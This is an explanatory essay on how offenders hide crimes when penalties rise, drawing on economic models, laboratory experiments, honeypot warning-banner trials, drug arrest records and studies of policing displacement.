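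### Arrests fall faster than crime

When the penalty rises from £20 to £400, the number of offenders falls by a third, but the number of detected offenders falls by 97%. Some of the drop in detected offenders is due to deterrence, but most is due to offenders hiding their offences better. An official who saw only the number of detected offenders would therefore greatly overestimate how much the higher penalties deter people from offending.

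Crime and arrests can even move in opposite directions. According to *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006), which extends Malik's model, tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as people commit more crimes. The reverse is also possible, so a rise in arrests doesn't necessarily mean that crime is getting worse. When the police made hiding half as effective in the example, the share of people who offended fell from 74% to 62%, but the share detected rose from 7.4% to about 12.3%.

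How serious this problem is depends on how an offence comes to light. The owner of a stolen bicycle usually notices the theft and may report it, even if nobody catches the thief. A drug sale, a secret agreement to fix prices or a driver glancing at a phone may leave no record unless someone detects it. For these offences, a count of arrests or tickets reflects both how much people offend and how well they hide it. The Queensland police officer who went from issuing one phone ticket a month to issuing none could not tell from the tickets alone whether fewer drivers were using their phones or more were hiding them.

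### When a harsher penalty increases crime

In the worked example, a higher penalty always reduces crime. The offender can lessen its effect by hiding more, but he can't end up better off than he was under the lower penalty, because if he could, he would already have been hiding that much. Crime can rise only if something else also changes, such as how hard the police look.

Friehe and Miceli add an enforcement agency that chooses its own effort, *e*, so that the chance of detection depends on both *e* and *x*. The agency tries to minimise the harm from crime plus the cost of its effort. When the penalty rises slightly, the share of people who offend changes by

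−(*p* + *s* · *p*ₑ · d*e*/d*s*) / *a*

Here *p*ₑ is how much an extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection, d*e*/d*s* is how the agency's effort responds to the penalty, and *a* is the largest benefit anyone could gain from the offence. The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary deterrent effect, which always reduces crime. The second term increases crime only if the agency cuts its effort when the penalty rises.

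An agency might cut back on police work because offenders have become harder to find. If officers used to uncover one offender per hour of work and now uncover one every three hours, the agency might reasonably use their time for other work. But it would have to cut back a lot before crime increased. In the worked example, suppose the penalty rises from £100 to £400 and the police work less, so that someone who takes no precautions has less than a 50% chance of detection. Offending increases only if that chance falls below 12.5%. If it falls to 10%, 76% of people offend, compared with 74% before the penalty went up.

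The kind of agency that Friehe and Miceli describe would not reduce its effort in this example. If its effort scales the whole detection curve up or down, its best level of effort does not depend on the penalty. For crime to rise, hiding has to reduce the effectiveness of police work more sharply than it does here.

Friehe and Miceli wanted to explain why the United States uses imprisonment much more than other developed countries without having correspondingly less crime. They suggest that voters may also think harsh sentences are fair, and may accept some extra crime in return. This is possible, but their paper has no data on whether police reduce their effort as sentences get longer.

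Offenders may also commit more crimes once they have taken steps to hide. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that more punishment or enforcement can increase crime when avoidance is possible. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim, 2008), an earlier paper about penalties for avoidance itself, gives the intuitive reason that crime and avoidance are generally complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

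Ned's case illustrates this because he chooses how many bicycles to steal. Suppose the best bicycle at the station is worth £95 to him, the next best £85, and so on in steps of £10. His chance of arrest is 5% per theft. He can lower it to 2% by spending £200 a month to rent a van and dress as a workman.

If the fine is £1,000, each theft without the disguise carries an expected fine of £50. Ned steals the five bicycles worth more than that and makes an average profit of £125. With the disguise, each theft would carry an expected fine of £20, so he would steal eight. His average profit after paying for the van would be £120, so he doesn't use the disguise.

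The fine then rises to £1,500. Without the disguise, the expected fine is £75 per theft, and the most Ned could make is £30 a month, from two or three bicycles. With it, the expected fine is £30, and he can make £45 a month by stealing seven, so he rents the van. The higher fine has increased his thefts from five a month to seven, because it led him to take a precaution that makes every theft safer.

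A fine of £2,000 would make him give up, because he could no longer cover the cost of the van. The perverse effect therefore occurs only over a certain range of penalties. It also depends on a precaution that covers many offences for one price. The worked example gave each person only one opportunity to offend, so it left out this possibility.

Nussim and Tabbach also show that better legal alternatives, such as job training, reduce both crime and avoidance. Suppose the fine is £1,500, and Ned could earn £10 from honest work in the time each theft takes. Every theft is now worth £10 less to him with or without the disguise, so the wage, unlike a higher fine, gives him no reason to hide. The van is no longer worth its cost, and he steals at most two bicycles.

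A higher penalty might also leave the number of offences unchanged but make each one worse. In *Crime and punishment*, Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) study price-fixing cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to charge more than they could if they competed. Many countries reduce the fine for a cartel member that informs on the others. Raising the general fine makes the cartel less valuable to its members, so informing becomes more tempting. To hold together, the cartel has to hide better. Because detection is then less likely, members are less likely to pay the extra fine for charging higher prices, so they can raise prices further.

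The result depends on how the fine increases. Raising fines by the same amount for every cartel can increase the overcharge, but making fines rise more steeply with the size of the overcharge, without raising their general level, reduces it. Jensen and colleagues also find that a higher fine always lowers the overcharge when there is no programme of reduced fines for informers. They cite earlier research which found that cartel members hid their activity by using unregistered phones and encrypted messages and by holding their illegal meetings in Switzerland.

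These results show that crime can rise in theory, but not that it usually does, and each depends on an assumption that the basic model lacks. The prediction that higher penalties lead to more hiding requires much weaker assumptions. It holds whenever offenders care about the penalty and can take steps to lower their chance of detection, and enforcement effort stays the same.

### Is hiding a waste?

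Sanchirico thinks the cost of hiding is large and that economists have mostly ignored it. They count what the state spends on finding offenders but not what offenders spend on staying hidden, even though both use time and money that people could have spent on something useful.

Most of his examples come from business. Many firms have a policy of regularly destroying old documents, partly to save on storage and partly to keep them out of future court cases. This costs firms money because it takes employees away from other work. The chip company Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day", when staff received burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. Other firms hired outside auditors to check that employees were destroying the documents they were supposed to.

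Lawyers also advise clients not to put things in writing. Even when nobody has done anything wrong, people then forget what they agreed and have to redo work. Lying can take as much effort as catching a liar, since a careful liar has to check train times, anticipate questions and speak to witnesses before the investigator does. Sanchirico doesn't have good figures for the total effort involved. He compares the roughly 4,000 full-time positions at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, with the 12,500 members of an American association of criminal defence lawyers, and admits the comparison is imprecise.

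In the worked example, offenders spend nothing on hiding when the penalty is £20, about £1,190 per 100 people when it is £100, and about £1,800 when it is £400. Raising the penalty from £100 to £400 prevents 14 more offences per 100 people, but offenders spend an extra £610 on hiding, or about £44 for each offence prevented. That would be worthwhile for burglary but not for littering, which does much less harm.

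Some of this waste would disappear if courts could avoid punishing people whose offences do more good than harm, such as a driver who speeds to get an injured child to hospital. In Malik's model, the state has a reason to separate these people from other offenders, because people who won't be punished have no need to hide. Sanchirico objects that this assumes courts can find out how much good and harm an offence did, which other offenders would also have a strong reason to hide.

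Tabbach (2010) argues in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that hiding is sometimes useful to society. Fines cost society little to impose, but prison takes away the prisoner's freedom and requires the public to pay for guards and buildings. If an offender spends money on hiding instead of going to prison, that expense still discourages offending, and the public doesn't have to pay to imprison him.

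The worked example shows how this could happen if *s* is a prison term that the offender would pay £100 to avoid. Offending costs £26.10 in total, £10 in expected prison and £16.10 in hiding, and 74% of people offend. If nobody could hide, a prison term about half as long would deter the same number of people. But the whole £26.10 would then have to come from expected prison, so society would need more than two and a half times as much imprisonment.

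For this reason, Tabbach argues that Malik's case against maximum penalties applies only when the punishment is a fine. He concludes that if the only punishment is prison, the sentence should still be as long as possible.

That conclusion is hard to accept outside the model. Prison also stops people from offending while they are inside, and an offender who hides well remains free. Some forms of hiding, such as bribing or threatening a witness, harm other people too. A victim may care about getting a stolen bicycle back, or at least learning who took it, and hiding makes both less likely. Still, Tabbach seems right on the narrower point that the money offenders spend on hiding is not all wasted if it discourages some of them and saves the public the cost of prison.

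### Paying to hide in a laboratory

Researchers can't easily observe how much real offenders spend on hiding, but they can give people a chance to steal and let them buy a lower risk of detection. *Legal Compliance and Detection Avoidance* (Bruttel, Friehe and Rehm, 2025) reports such experiments with students in Germany.

In the first experiment, in 2010, 153 students played in groups of three. One player could take 5 points from another, and the third acted as the enforcer. Each point was worth €1. A thief had a 25% chance of being detected and fined 10 points. He could spend up to 2 points to lower that chance, at 0.1 points per percentage point, to a minimum of 5%.

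Hiding only breaks even at these rates. Spending 0.1 points lowers the chance of a 10-point fine by one percentage point, which reduces the expected fine by 0.1 points. A risk-neutral thief should therefore be indifferent between spending nothing, 2 points or any amount in between. Stealing is still profitable, since he gains 5 points and expects to lose only 2.5.

Thieves still spent a lot. In one version of the game, the victim received the fine and chance alone decided whether an investigation took place. Thieves in this version spent an average of 1.66 points out of a possible 2. They spent an average of 1.34 points in the other version, where the enforcer received the fine and took part in the investigation by picking a number that had to match one drawn by a computer.

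Both averages include only the players who stole: 13 people in the first version (half the potential thieves) and 17 in the second (68%). Averaged over everyone who had the chance to steal, spending on concealment was about 0.83 points in the first version and 0.91 in the second. The averages for thieves are more relevant to the model because they show how much people spent on concealment once they had decided to offend, but they come from very few people.

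A larger experiment in 2024 gave a less striking result. All 228 participants said what they would do as the potential thief, and the amounts in points were ten times larger, but each point was worth a tenth as much. About half stole. The thieves spent an average of 11.7 points out of 20 when the victim received the money and 10.9 when the enforcer did, a difference that could be due to chance. People who didn't care and picked amounts at random would have averaged 10, so the overall figures are weak evidence that people like to hide more than is profitable.

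Individual thieves varied widely around these averages. When the victim received the money, more than a fifth of the thieves spent nothing on hiding and more than 30% spent the maximum. Participants' ratings of their own willingness to take risks did not predict how much they spent, although people who dislike risk might be expected to pay a fixed amount to make a large loss less likely, as they do when they buy insurance. Women stole less often than men overall, but the women who did steal spent more on hiding than the men who stole.

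Morality also seems to have mattered, although the basic economic model leaves it out. About half the participants in the 2024 experiment turned down a theft that would have made them money on average. They also disapproved of hiding, rating the maximum spending on avoidance at about −0.5 on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), close to the −0.6 they gave the theft itself. Some people who would steal may therefore still feel uneasy about covering it up.

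The experiments did not test the model's central prediction, because the fine stayed the same relative to the theft in every version. Bruttel and colleagues varied who received the money and what the enforcer did. Varying the fine would be a good test, because hiding exactly breaks even in the game as designed. In the 2010 game, a risk-neutral thief should spend nothing on hiding if the fine is 9 points, but the full 2 points if it is 11.

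## Do warnings and arrests change how people offend?

Researchers can rarely choose at random which thieves or drug dealers face a threat. They have done so with people who break into computers, by setting up decoy machines and displaying a warning on a random selection of them. For other offences, they have had to rely more on arrest records and repeated surveys of the same people.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

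A honeypot is a decoy computer. It looks like an ordinary machine on a university network, but nobody uses it for work, so anyone who logs in is trespassing. Intruders usually get in by having a program guess passwords. In most of these trials, the honeypot rejected every guess up to a set number, often between 150 and 200, and then let the intruder in. The intruder could return for 30 days while the researchers logged what he typed.

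*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two such experiments, the first with 86 computers and the second with 502. Some of the computers showed every intruder a banner that threatened criminal and civil penalties for unauthorised use and warned that the owners might pass evidence to the police. The others showed no warning. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

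The banner did not reduce the number of intrusions. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews crime prevention programmes, gives a slightly lower total for the first experiment, with an average of about 12 intrusions on the 42 computers with a banner and about 10 on the 44 without one. This difference could be due to chance. The banner did shorten intruders' visits, though it did not make them leave immediately.

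The effect on visit length was modest. START, the University of Maryland research consortium that helped fund the work, announced in *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner made intruders over 20% more likely to end a session sooner. This seems to mean that someone still logged in was about 20% more likely to leave at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant during a visit, a 20% increase would shorten an average visit of ten minutes to about eight minutes and 20 seconds. In the announcement, Maimon gives the example of a hacker who stays for five minutes instead of ten, which suggests a much larger effect.

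Later papers describe the result for first intrusions in different ways. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, write that the banner significantly increased "the rate of first system trespassing termination". In the kind of statistics the researchers used, this means that visits ended sooner on the whole, not that more intruders gave up as soon as they saw the banner, which the original paper specifically denies. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the 2014 paper supports this reading, reporting that first intrusions were shorter but did not end immediately.

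Maimon and colleagues also used a very strict test for leaving immediately. They counted only visits that ended within five seconds, and the banner was more than 80 words long, so few people could have read it in that time.

A shorter visit is restrictive deterrence in the broad sense. The intruder may have done less damage, or he may have hurried and still done everything he planned. To tell which, researchers need to know what he did while he was logged in.

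### What intruders typed

Intruders have to type commands to steal files or damage a system, so *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) examined whether a warning banner stopped them from typing. In the trial, which ran for seven months in 2013, 324 computers displayed a banner telling intruders that they were under continuous surveillance, and 336 displayed no banner. Computers with the banner had an average of 4.48 intrusions each, almost the same as the 4.44 on those without it.

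Overall, the banner made no significant difference to whether intruders typed anything on the first visit. The researchers found an effect only in longer visits. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers' Active Engagement* (2015) reports that, among intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type commands.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the banner could affect who stayed for 50 seconds. Suppose that, without a banner, 50 intruders stay that long and 40 of them (80%) type something. With a banner, five more who would have left after 45 seconds stay past 50 seconds to read it, then leave without typing. The share who type falls to 73%, even though the banner has not discouraged anyone from typing.

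The results for second visits are somewhat stronger. On computers where nobody had typed during the first visit, intruders typed during 38% of second visits with the banner and 47% without it. The banner had little effect on who typed during the first visit, so these two groups were probably similar to begin with. Where someone had typed during the first visit, the figures were 67% with the banner and 63% without it. The banner may have discouraged people who were still undecided but not people who had already started.

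Readers of this trial have drawn different conclusions. *Restrictive Deterrence and the Severity of Hackers' Attacks on Compromised Computer Systems*, a thesis that appears to use the same data, states without qualification that the banner had a restrictive deterrent effect in both first and second sessions. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support". CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective", based on this trial and two other studies. That rating is fair if the aim is to keep intruders out, but it gives little weight to the smaller changes in how they behave.

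The third study in that review, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017), examined commands for moving around a system and for changing who can open a file. It used 502 computers on 300 internet addresses over six months, as did the second experiment from 2014, so it looks like a new analysis of that trial rather than an independent replication.

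Across all intruders, the banner had no significant effect on either kind of command. But intruders with an ordinary user's account were less likely to type these commands if they saw it. The banner had no measurable effect on intruders with an administrator's account, which gives full control of the machine, possibly because administrators can delete records of what they have done and so have less to fear from a warning about monitoring. Only 138 of the 553 intrusions in which someone typed commands, about a quarter, came through ordinary accounts.

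### Covering their tracks

None of these measures shows whether warned intruders took more care to hide. Maimon, Testa and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Predictably Deterrable?* by looking for commands that could erase evidence of a visit. They found that clear signs of surveillance made intruders more likely to use such commands. Maimon's slides, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, give figures for 190 computers. Some displayed a surveillance banner, some ran monitoring software that an intruder might notice, some had both, and some had neither.

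| Signs of surveillance | Computers where intruders removed files | Cleared the command history | Deleted the command history | Did any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% | 23% | 57% |
| Software only | 44% | 11% | 12% | 51% |
| Banner only | 72% | 30% | 15% | 72% |
| Banner and software | 74% | 26% | 35% | 78% |

With both the banner and the software, the share of computers where intruders used at least one of these commands rose from 57% to 78%, which is about 1.4 times as high. The slides give the increase in likelihood as 2.67 times, but that figure is an odds ratio.

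These figures are the closest the banner trials come to showing that a threat can increase concealment, but they depend heavily on classifying the command that removes files as concealment. That command accounts for most of the increase. An intruder might delete a file to hide his presence, to cause damage or to clear space for his own programs. Howell and colleagues count the same command as a way of changing the system, and Smith counts it as a way of disabling the system. Clearing or deleting the command history is much better evidence of hiding, because the history records what the intruder typed, but the pattern is less consistent. Intruders deleted the history more often when they faced both the banner and the software, but less often when they faced only the banner.

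In another group of 268 computers, the banner made no significant difference to whether intruders covered their tracks. Maimon and colleagues add that intruders were less likely to cover their tracks if no further threat followed the first signs of detection, so a single warning may not be enough to make people hide.

Howell and colleagues studied a different precaution, checking for other people on the computer. Just as a burglar might check whether anyone is home, an intruder can run commands that show who else is using the computer and what it is doing. If a warning frightens intruders, they might run these commands earlier. The researchers used 295 honeypots at a Chinese university and displayed a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or nothing. Intruders typed commands in 478 of the 1,548 break-ins.

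They started with one of these checks in 61% of the attacks without a message, 62% of those with either kind of threat and 56% of those with the moral appeal. These differences could easily be due to chance. Of 36 comparisons between a message and no message, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Howell and colleagues suggest that some intruders could not read the messages. They also point out that the most cautious people may have left without typing, which would have removed them from the sample.

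In an earlier thesis using the same data, *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, Jones found that the moral appeal reduced how often people typed commands, while neither threat made a significant difference. Such a result could be useful for protecting computers, but it isn't evidence of deterrence, because the moral appeal did not threaten punishment.

### Did intruders believe the threat?

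Intruders have good reasons to doubt a warning banner, which costs nothing to display. Steinmetz (2017) points out in *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* that computer networks can help offenders hide who and where they are. Smith adds that hackers may ignore a threat if they see no reason to expect punishment, and that some enjoy the challenge of avoiding detection. A warning could even encourage them.

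Intruders may also have learned during the trials that the threat was empty. A banner appeared at each login, but the computer stayed open for the full 30 days, so an intruder who came back a few times would have seen that nothing had happened after his earlier visits. As with the drivers whose parents paid their fines, escaping punishment could have undone the effect of the warning. These experiments therefore measure how people respond to a notice about punishment and provide no evidence about what happens when the authorities catch and punish some hackers.

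Smith tested a more personal sign that intruders had been detected, using 249 computers at a university in Israel. Messages on about half of them asked intruders who they were and why they were there, displayed the internet address they were using and told them to disconnect. The messages did not significantly change how often intruders downloaded files, deleted files or shut down programs.

The one clear difference was in the use of a command that lists what a user has typed. It appeared in about 8% of sessions with the messages and 0.3% of sessions without them. Intruders may have run it to see what the system had recorded about them, or the software that produced one of the messages may have run it, because that message displayed a record of the intruder's recent activity.

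Another experiment in Maimon's slides found a far larger effect than any banner had. The researchers varied who appeared to be logged in to 251 honeypots. Computers with nobody else logged in had an average of 18.5 intrusions each, compared with 23.8 for those with one ordinary user and 26.7 for those with ten. When an administrator appeared to be logged in, the average was only 4.3, and adding nine ordinary users made little difference.

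An administrator who is already logged in might notice an intruder within minutes and lock him out, whereas a banner only warns of possible prosecution. Intruders seem to check whether anyone else is there. In the Chinese trial, 40% of the attacks without a message began with a command that shows who else is logged in. The result fits the broader finding that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, but it may not all be deterrence. An intruder might leave because he expects to lose access soon, without worrying about punishment. He could also break into another computer the same day, and the researchers would still have counted one fewer intrusion.

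### People or programs?

Much of the traffic Smith recorded was probably automatic, so many of the "intruders" may not have been people. A program can guess a password, log in to confirm that it works, and leave without typing anything. The 60,449 sessions came from only 1,429 internet addresses, about 42 sessions per address, and most of the commands she studied each appeared in fewer than 1% of sessions.

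Intrusions by programs that ignore banners would hide any effect on people. Suppose programs carry out 90 of every 100 intrusions, and a banner prevents half of the ten carried out by people. The total falls by only 5%, which a trial could easily miss. The absence of a reduction in intrusions is therefore weak evidence about how human hackers respond to threats. The reductions in visit length are harder to explain by automation, because a program that ignored the banner would not leave sooner because of it.

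People are still involved in some of these attacks. Bergeron's *The level of human involvement behind Remote Desktop Protocol brute-force attacks* examined about 3.4 million login attempts on honeypots over three months and found that attackers used several strategies. SoS-VO's *RDP Honeypot Targeted 3.5 Million Times in Brute-Force Attacks* describes the same project and reports that the attacks followed a daily schedule much like office hours. Someone may have been starting the programs in the morning and checking the results later. If so, a banner would influence that person only if the program reported it.

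### Drug arrests in South Australia

The most detailed evidence on people who already have something to fear from the police comes from arrest records. In *No change is a good change?*, Gallupe, Bouchard and Caulkins (2011) analysed 26,819 drug arrests, covering every drug offence recorded in South Australia from 2000 to 2007, to find out whether people who changed their behaviour after an arrest avoided the police for longer.

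The police generally rearrested people sooner if they had switched to a different location, or to a drug or charge of different seriousness. Gallupe and colleagues suggest that a dealer who enters an unfamiliar market makes mistakes. This is plausible because the dealers who were interviewed relied on local knowledge and on people they trusted. A dealer who moves across the city to avoid officers who recognize him also leaves behind the people who would have warned him about an informant.

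Among people arrested repeatedly for growing cannabis, by contrast, those who changed location went longer before their next arrest, as did those who increased their number of plants. A grower does not need a busy street or a steady flow of strangers, so moving may disrupt his business less than it disrupts a dealer's. The finding about extra plants is harder to explain, because a larger crop should be easier to notice.

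The longer gap may have come first. A grower who goes three years without being arrested has more time to expand and is more likely to have moved house. A change in behaviour appears in these records only at the next arrest, so the researchers could not tell when it happened. This makes the growers' results hard to interpret, but it makes the main finding slightly more convincing. If people accumulated changes over time, those with longer gaps between arrests should have changed more, but among drug offenders in general they had changed less.

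The main finding has another possible explanation. Some people sell several drugs in several places and offend very often. They would be arrested sooner because they commit more offences, and their next arrest would be more likely to involve a different drug or location. Frequent offending would then explain both the switching and the sooner arrest, without the switching causing the arrest.

Gallupe and colleagues conclude that the people who avoided arrest longest seemed to keep the same general pattern of offending while using subtle methods to avoid the police. The first part of this conclusion comes from police records. The second is an interpretation, because the records show where an arrest took place and what the charge was, but not whether the dealer had started screening his customers or keeping his stock at a friend's house.

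### What the time between arrests leaves out

The time until someone's next arrest depends on how often he offends and on how likely the police are to catch him each time. If he commits *n* offences a month, each with a chance *p* of arrest, his average wait is about

1 / (*n* × *p*) months

Ned could expect an arrest every two months when he stole ten bicycles a month with a 5% risk of arrest per theft. Suppose the police arrest and release him, then don't arrest him again for five months, which is also his new average time between arrests. The table shows four things he might have done.

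| What Ned does after his arrest | Thefts per month | Chance of arrest per theft | Average wait for the next arrest | Thefts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 10 | 5% | 2 months | 20 |
| Steals less | 4 | 5% | 5 months | 20 |
| Hides better | 10 | 2% | 5 months | 50 |
| Hides much better and steals more | 20 | 1% | 5 months | 100 |

The police file would look the same in the last three cases, so a researcher who treated a longer wait as a sign of success would reach the same conclusion whether Ned had cut his thefts by more than half or doubled them.

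Ned might also have spent three of the five months in jail, or moved to another state. A person who has given up crime, one who has died and one who has become very good at hiding all stop being arrested. Drug dealers may also go longer between arrests without having changed anything if officers spend the summer on a burglary campaign.

A researcher could separate these explanations with a second measure of offending that does not depend on the police catching anyone. Victims' reports could work for bicycle theft, though they would not show who the thief was. For drug sales, the researcher would have to ask the offenders.

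### Asking people about their own offending

*Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, by Loughran, Brame and colleagues, describes a US project that followed more than 1,300 serious young offenders for seven years after a conviction. Using data from this project, Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest raised the young people's estimates of their risk of being caught by about 5% on average. An arrest has to raise this estimate to deter someone, but the increase does not show what they will do next.

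Paternoster's study of high school students comes closer to connecting perceived risk with behaviour because researchers questioned the same students more than once, a design known as a panel. Getting away with offences can itself lower a person's estimate of the risk. In a single survey, a student who had shoplifted several times without getting caught would report little fear of punishment, and it would look as if his lack of fear had caused the offending. With a panel, researchers can compare what students believed at one point with what they did afterwards.

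Paternoster also separated decisions that arrest records do not distinguish, including whether to start offending, whether to continue and how often to offend. In his view, restrictive deterrence applies only to people who have already decided to offend. He found a link between perceived risk and how often students offended, which supports restrictive deterrence in Gibbs's original sense. But the offences were minor, so the result may not apply to someone who sells drugs for a living.

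He analysed frequency with a tobit model, which is designed for data with many zeros, such as a survey in which most students report no offences. The usual version assumes that the same influences, in the same proportions, determine whether someone offends and how much. This assumption fits poorly with the idea that these are separate decisions, and it means that some of the apparent restraint among offenders could come from students who never offended.

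Self-reports avoid the main problem with arrest records, since students can admit to offences the police never discovered. But self-reports depend on honesty. A student who is especially afraid of getting caught may also be less willing to admit an offence on a questionnaire, and the data would look the same as if the student had offended less.

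## When enforcement tightens, how much offending ends and how much moves or is hidden?

Researchers who follow individuals through arrest records and surveys lose track of people who move away or stop responding. They can avoid this problem by measuring offending across a whole area or market when enforcement tightens. If extra patrols prevent 20 burglaries on one street but the surrounding streets have 15 more, most of the burglaries have moved, regardless of who commits them.

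Studies of this kind have found very different results. Police who concentrate on high-crime places usually reduce crime there without pushing much of it into nearby areas. But drunk drivers in India, fish sellers in Chile and companies in Ecuador all found ways around new enforcement, and the companies that responded to it offset nearly all of the gain.

### Does crime move around the corner?

Crime clusters in a small number of places, called hot spots. Critics of sending extra police there argue that offenders will just move to the next street. But crime can fall in the surrounding streets as well, perhaps because offenders don't know where the extra policing ends. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

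In *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of efforts to reduce crime at particular places, from extra patrols to cleaning up vacant lots. They conclude that these efforts do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. In one of the reviews, Braga and Weisburd (2020) combined 60 tests of hot spots policing and estimated that it reduced crime at the treated places by 16%. Another review covered 34 studies of problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to find and remove the cause of a recurring problem. Crime and disorder fell by an average of 34%, with no significant displacement and some signs of improvement in nearby areas.

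A newer review, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024), combined 59 tests of policing aimed at social and physical disorder and similarly found that crime also fell in surrounding areas. The largest reductions came from projects that changed conditions at the targeted places. That makes the result harder to attribute to deterrence, because clearing a derelict lot, like fitting steering locks to new British cars, can prevent a crime without making anyone more afraid of arrest.

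A single study can easily miss displacement. Suppose thieves take 100 bicycles a month from Ned's station and 400 from the streets around it. Patrols cut thefts at the station to 80, but the other 20 move to the surrounding streets. Thefts there rise by only 5%, to 420, and a monthly count that averages 400 often varies by 20 through chance alone. The patrols would seem to have prevented 20 thefts, even though the total hadn't changed.

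Combining many studies reduces this problem. The combined results lean slightly towards a decrease in crime in nearby areas. If crime usually moved there, they should show an increase, even if most of the individual studies could not. This is good evidence against large displacement to nearby streets, but it doesn't rule out a small amount. The evidence also comes from fewer studies than the totals suggest. One review that Abt and colleagues examined found 44 studies that looked for displacement after focused policing, but could calculate effects for only 16.

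Offenders might also move further than the next few streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a 2014 review of 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon there too. But none of these studies assigned areas at random, so other differences between the areas may have affected the results.

Some kinds of crime probably move more easily than others. In a randomised trial in Bogotá, Colombia, extra patrols seem to have pushed some property crime onto other streets but moved little violent crime. A thief can find something to steal on many streets, but someone who wants to attack a particular rival has to go where the rival is. Abt and colleagues looked for reviews that covered violence in public places and excluded those that dealt only with non-violent crime, so their overview may understate how much theft moves elsewhere.

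Drug dealing is another possible exception. *Like aspirin for arthritis*, a study of online drug crackdowns, reports that earlier research on street crackdowns found mostly short-lived effects followed by considerable displacement. But one review in the 2024 overview found that focused street policing reduced drug crime by 22%. Drug-related calls to the police fell by 12%, which could be due to chance.

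Neither figure shows how much dealing stopped. If dealers moved from the street into apartments, as the Kansas City officers wanted, the police and the neighbours would notice fewer sales. This is less of a measurement problem for crimes that victims report, such as burglary. The reviews are therefore much better evidence about whether crime moves than about whether offenders hide it.

### Drug sellers who could change their names

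An online seller can switch markets without physically moving. Darknet markets are websites that hide the identities of buyers and sellers, and buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency. In May 2014, American police arrested Jeremy Donagal, known as the "Xanax King", who sold drugs on the darknet market Silk Road 2. They then used his account to make deliveries and arrested about 60 buyers.

*Shedding Light on the Dark* (Chan, He and colleagues, 2020) compared Silk Road 2 with two other large markets, Agora and Evolution, before and after news of the arrests came out in June, using the number of customer reviews as a measure of sales. Relative to the other markets, the average American vendor on Silk Road 2 sold 36% less after the news, and the number of these vendors fell by 59%. The published version (2023) gives figures of 39% and 56%, as quoted in *The Economics of Prohibition Doom Plans To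 Reduce Drug Use*, a Reason magazine article critical of the research.

These falls are large, but some vendors may have moved to other markets. That could also exaggerate the result, because those markets were the comparison group. Suppose Silk Road 2 and Agora each have 100 sales a week, and ten sales move from Silk Road 2 to Agora. Silk Road 2 now has 90 sales and Agora has 110, so sales on Silk Road 2 have fallen by 18% relative to Agora, even though the total is still 200.

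Chan and colleagues looked for vendors who had moved from Silk Road 2 to Agora and Evolution. They found no increase in new vendors on those markets after the arrests, and few of the newcomers used the name of a Silk Road 2 vendor. They reasoned that a vendor who moved would want to keep his name because customers take a long time to trust a new one.

Other research casts doubt on that reasoning. *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined what vendors did after police shut down the Hansa market and found that few simply migrated. Some changed their usernames or encryption keys, and many started again with a new identity, giving up the reputation they had built. Matching usernames would miss these people, and counting newcomers would catch them only if they went to one of the two markets in the comparison. According to Reason, the published paper acknowledges that its analysis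 cannot show whether vendors migrated.

*Shedding Light on the Dark* reports that the arrests deterred small vendors most, and Reason notes that sales by larger vendors rose. Some buyers may have changed suppliers, much as cautious dealers in Texas may have left room for bolder ones. The study is strong evidence that the arrests frightened people away from one website, but weaker evidence that they reduced drug sales overall.

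Closing a whole market gives vendors an even stronger reason to move, because they can only keep selling online elsewhere. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* examines 83 Swedish vendors who moved to a German-run market called Archetyp after their own market closed. Successful vendors seem to have moved first and encouraged others to follow. But because all 83 moved to Archetyp, we can't tell from their records how many other vendors quit.

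### Drivers who could take another road

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan that directly tested whether offenders take advantage of gaps in enforcement. The researchers worked with the state police on a campaign against drunk driving. The main phase in 2011 covered 183 police stations serving about 30 million people.

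Each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers randomly assigned stations to hold checkpoints only at the best place, to rotate among all three on random days, or to hold none. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week. A station that rotated two checkpoints a week would visit each place about twice every three weeks.

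The campaign was a big change because drivers had faced almost no enforcement before. Surveyors watched roads near stations in the comparison group on 925 nights and saw a police checkpoint on only seven of those nights.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the following three months. Stations with rotating checkpoints had larger reductions, of 35% for accidents and 36% for deaths, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints alone, but in the detailed results those figures cover all the stations with checkpoints.

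Banerjee and colleagues counted accidents on every road in each station's area, including roads without checkpoints, so the total would include any crashes by drunk drivers who had moved to another road in the area. A count from the policed road alone could have made the fixed checkpoints look successful. However, the measure is limited because the police records don't show which accidents involved alcohol.

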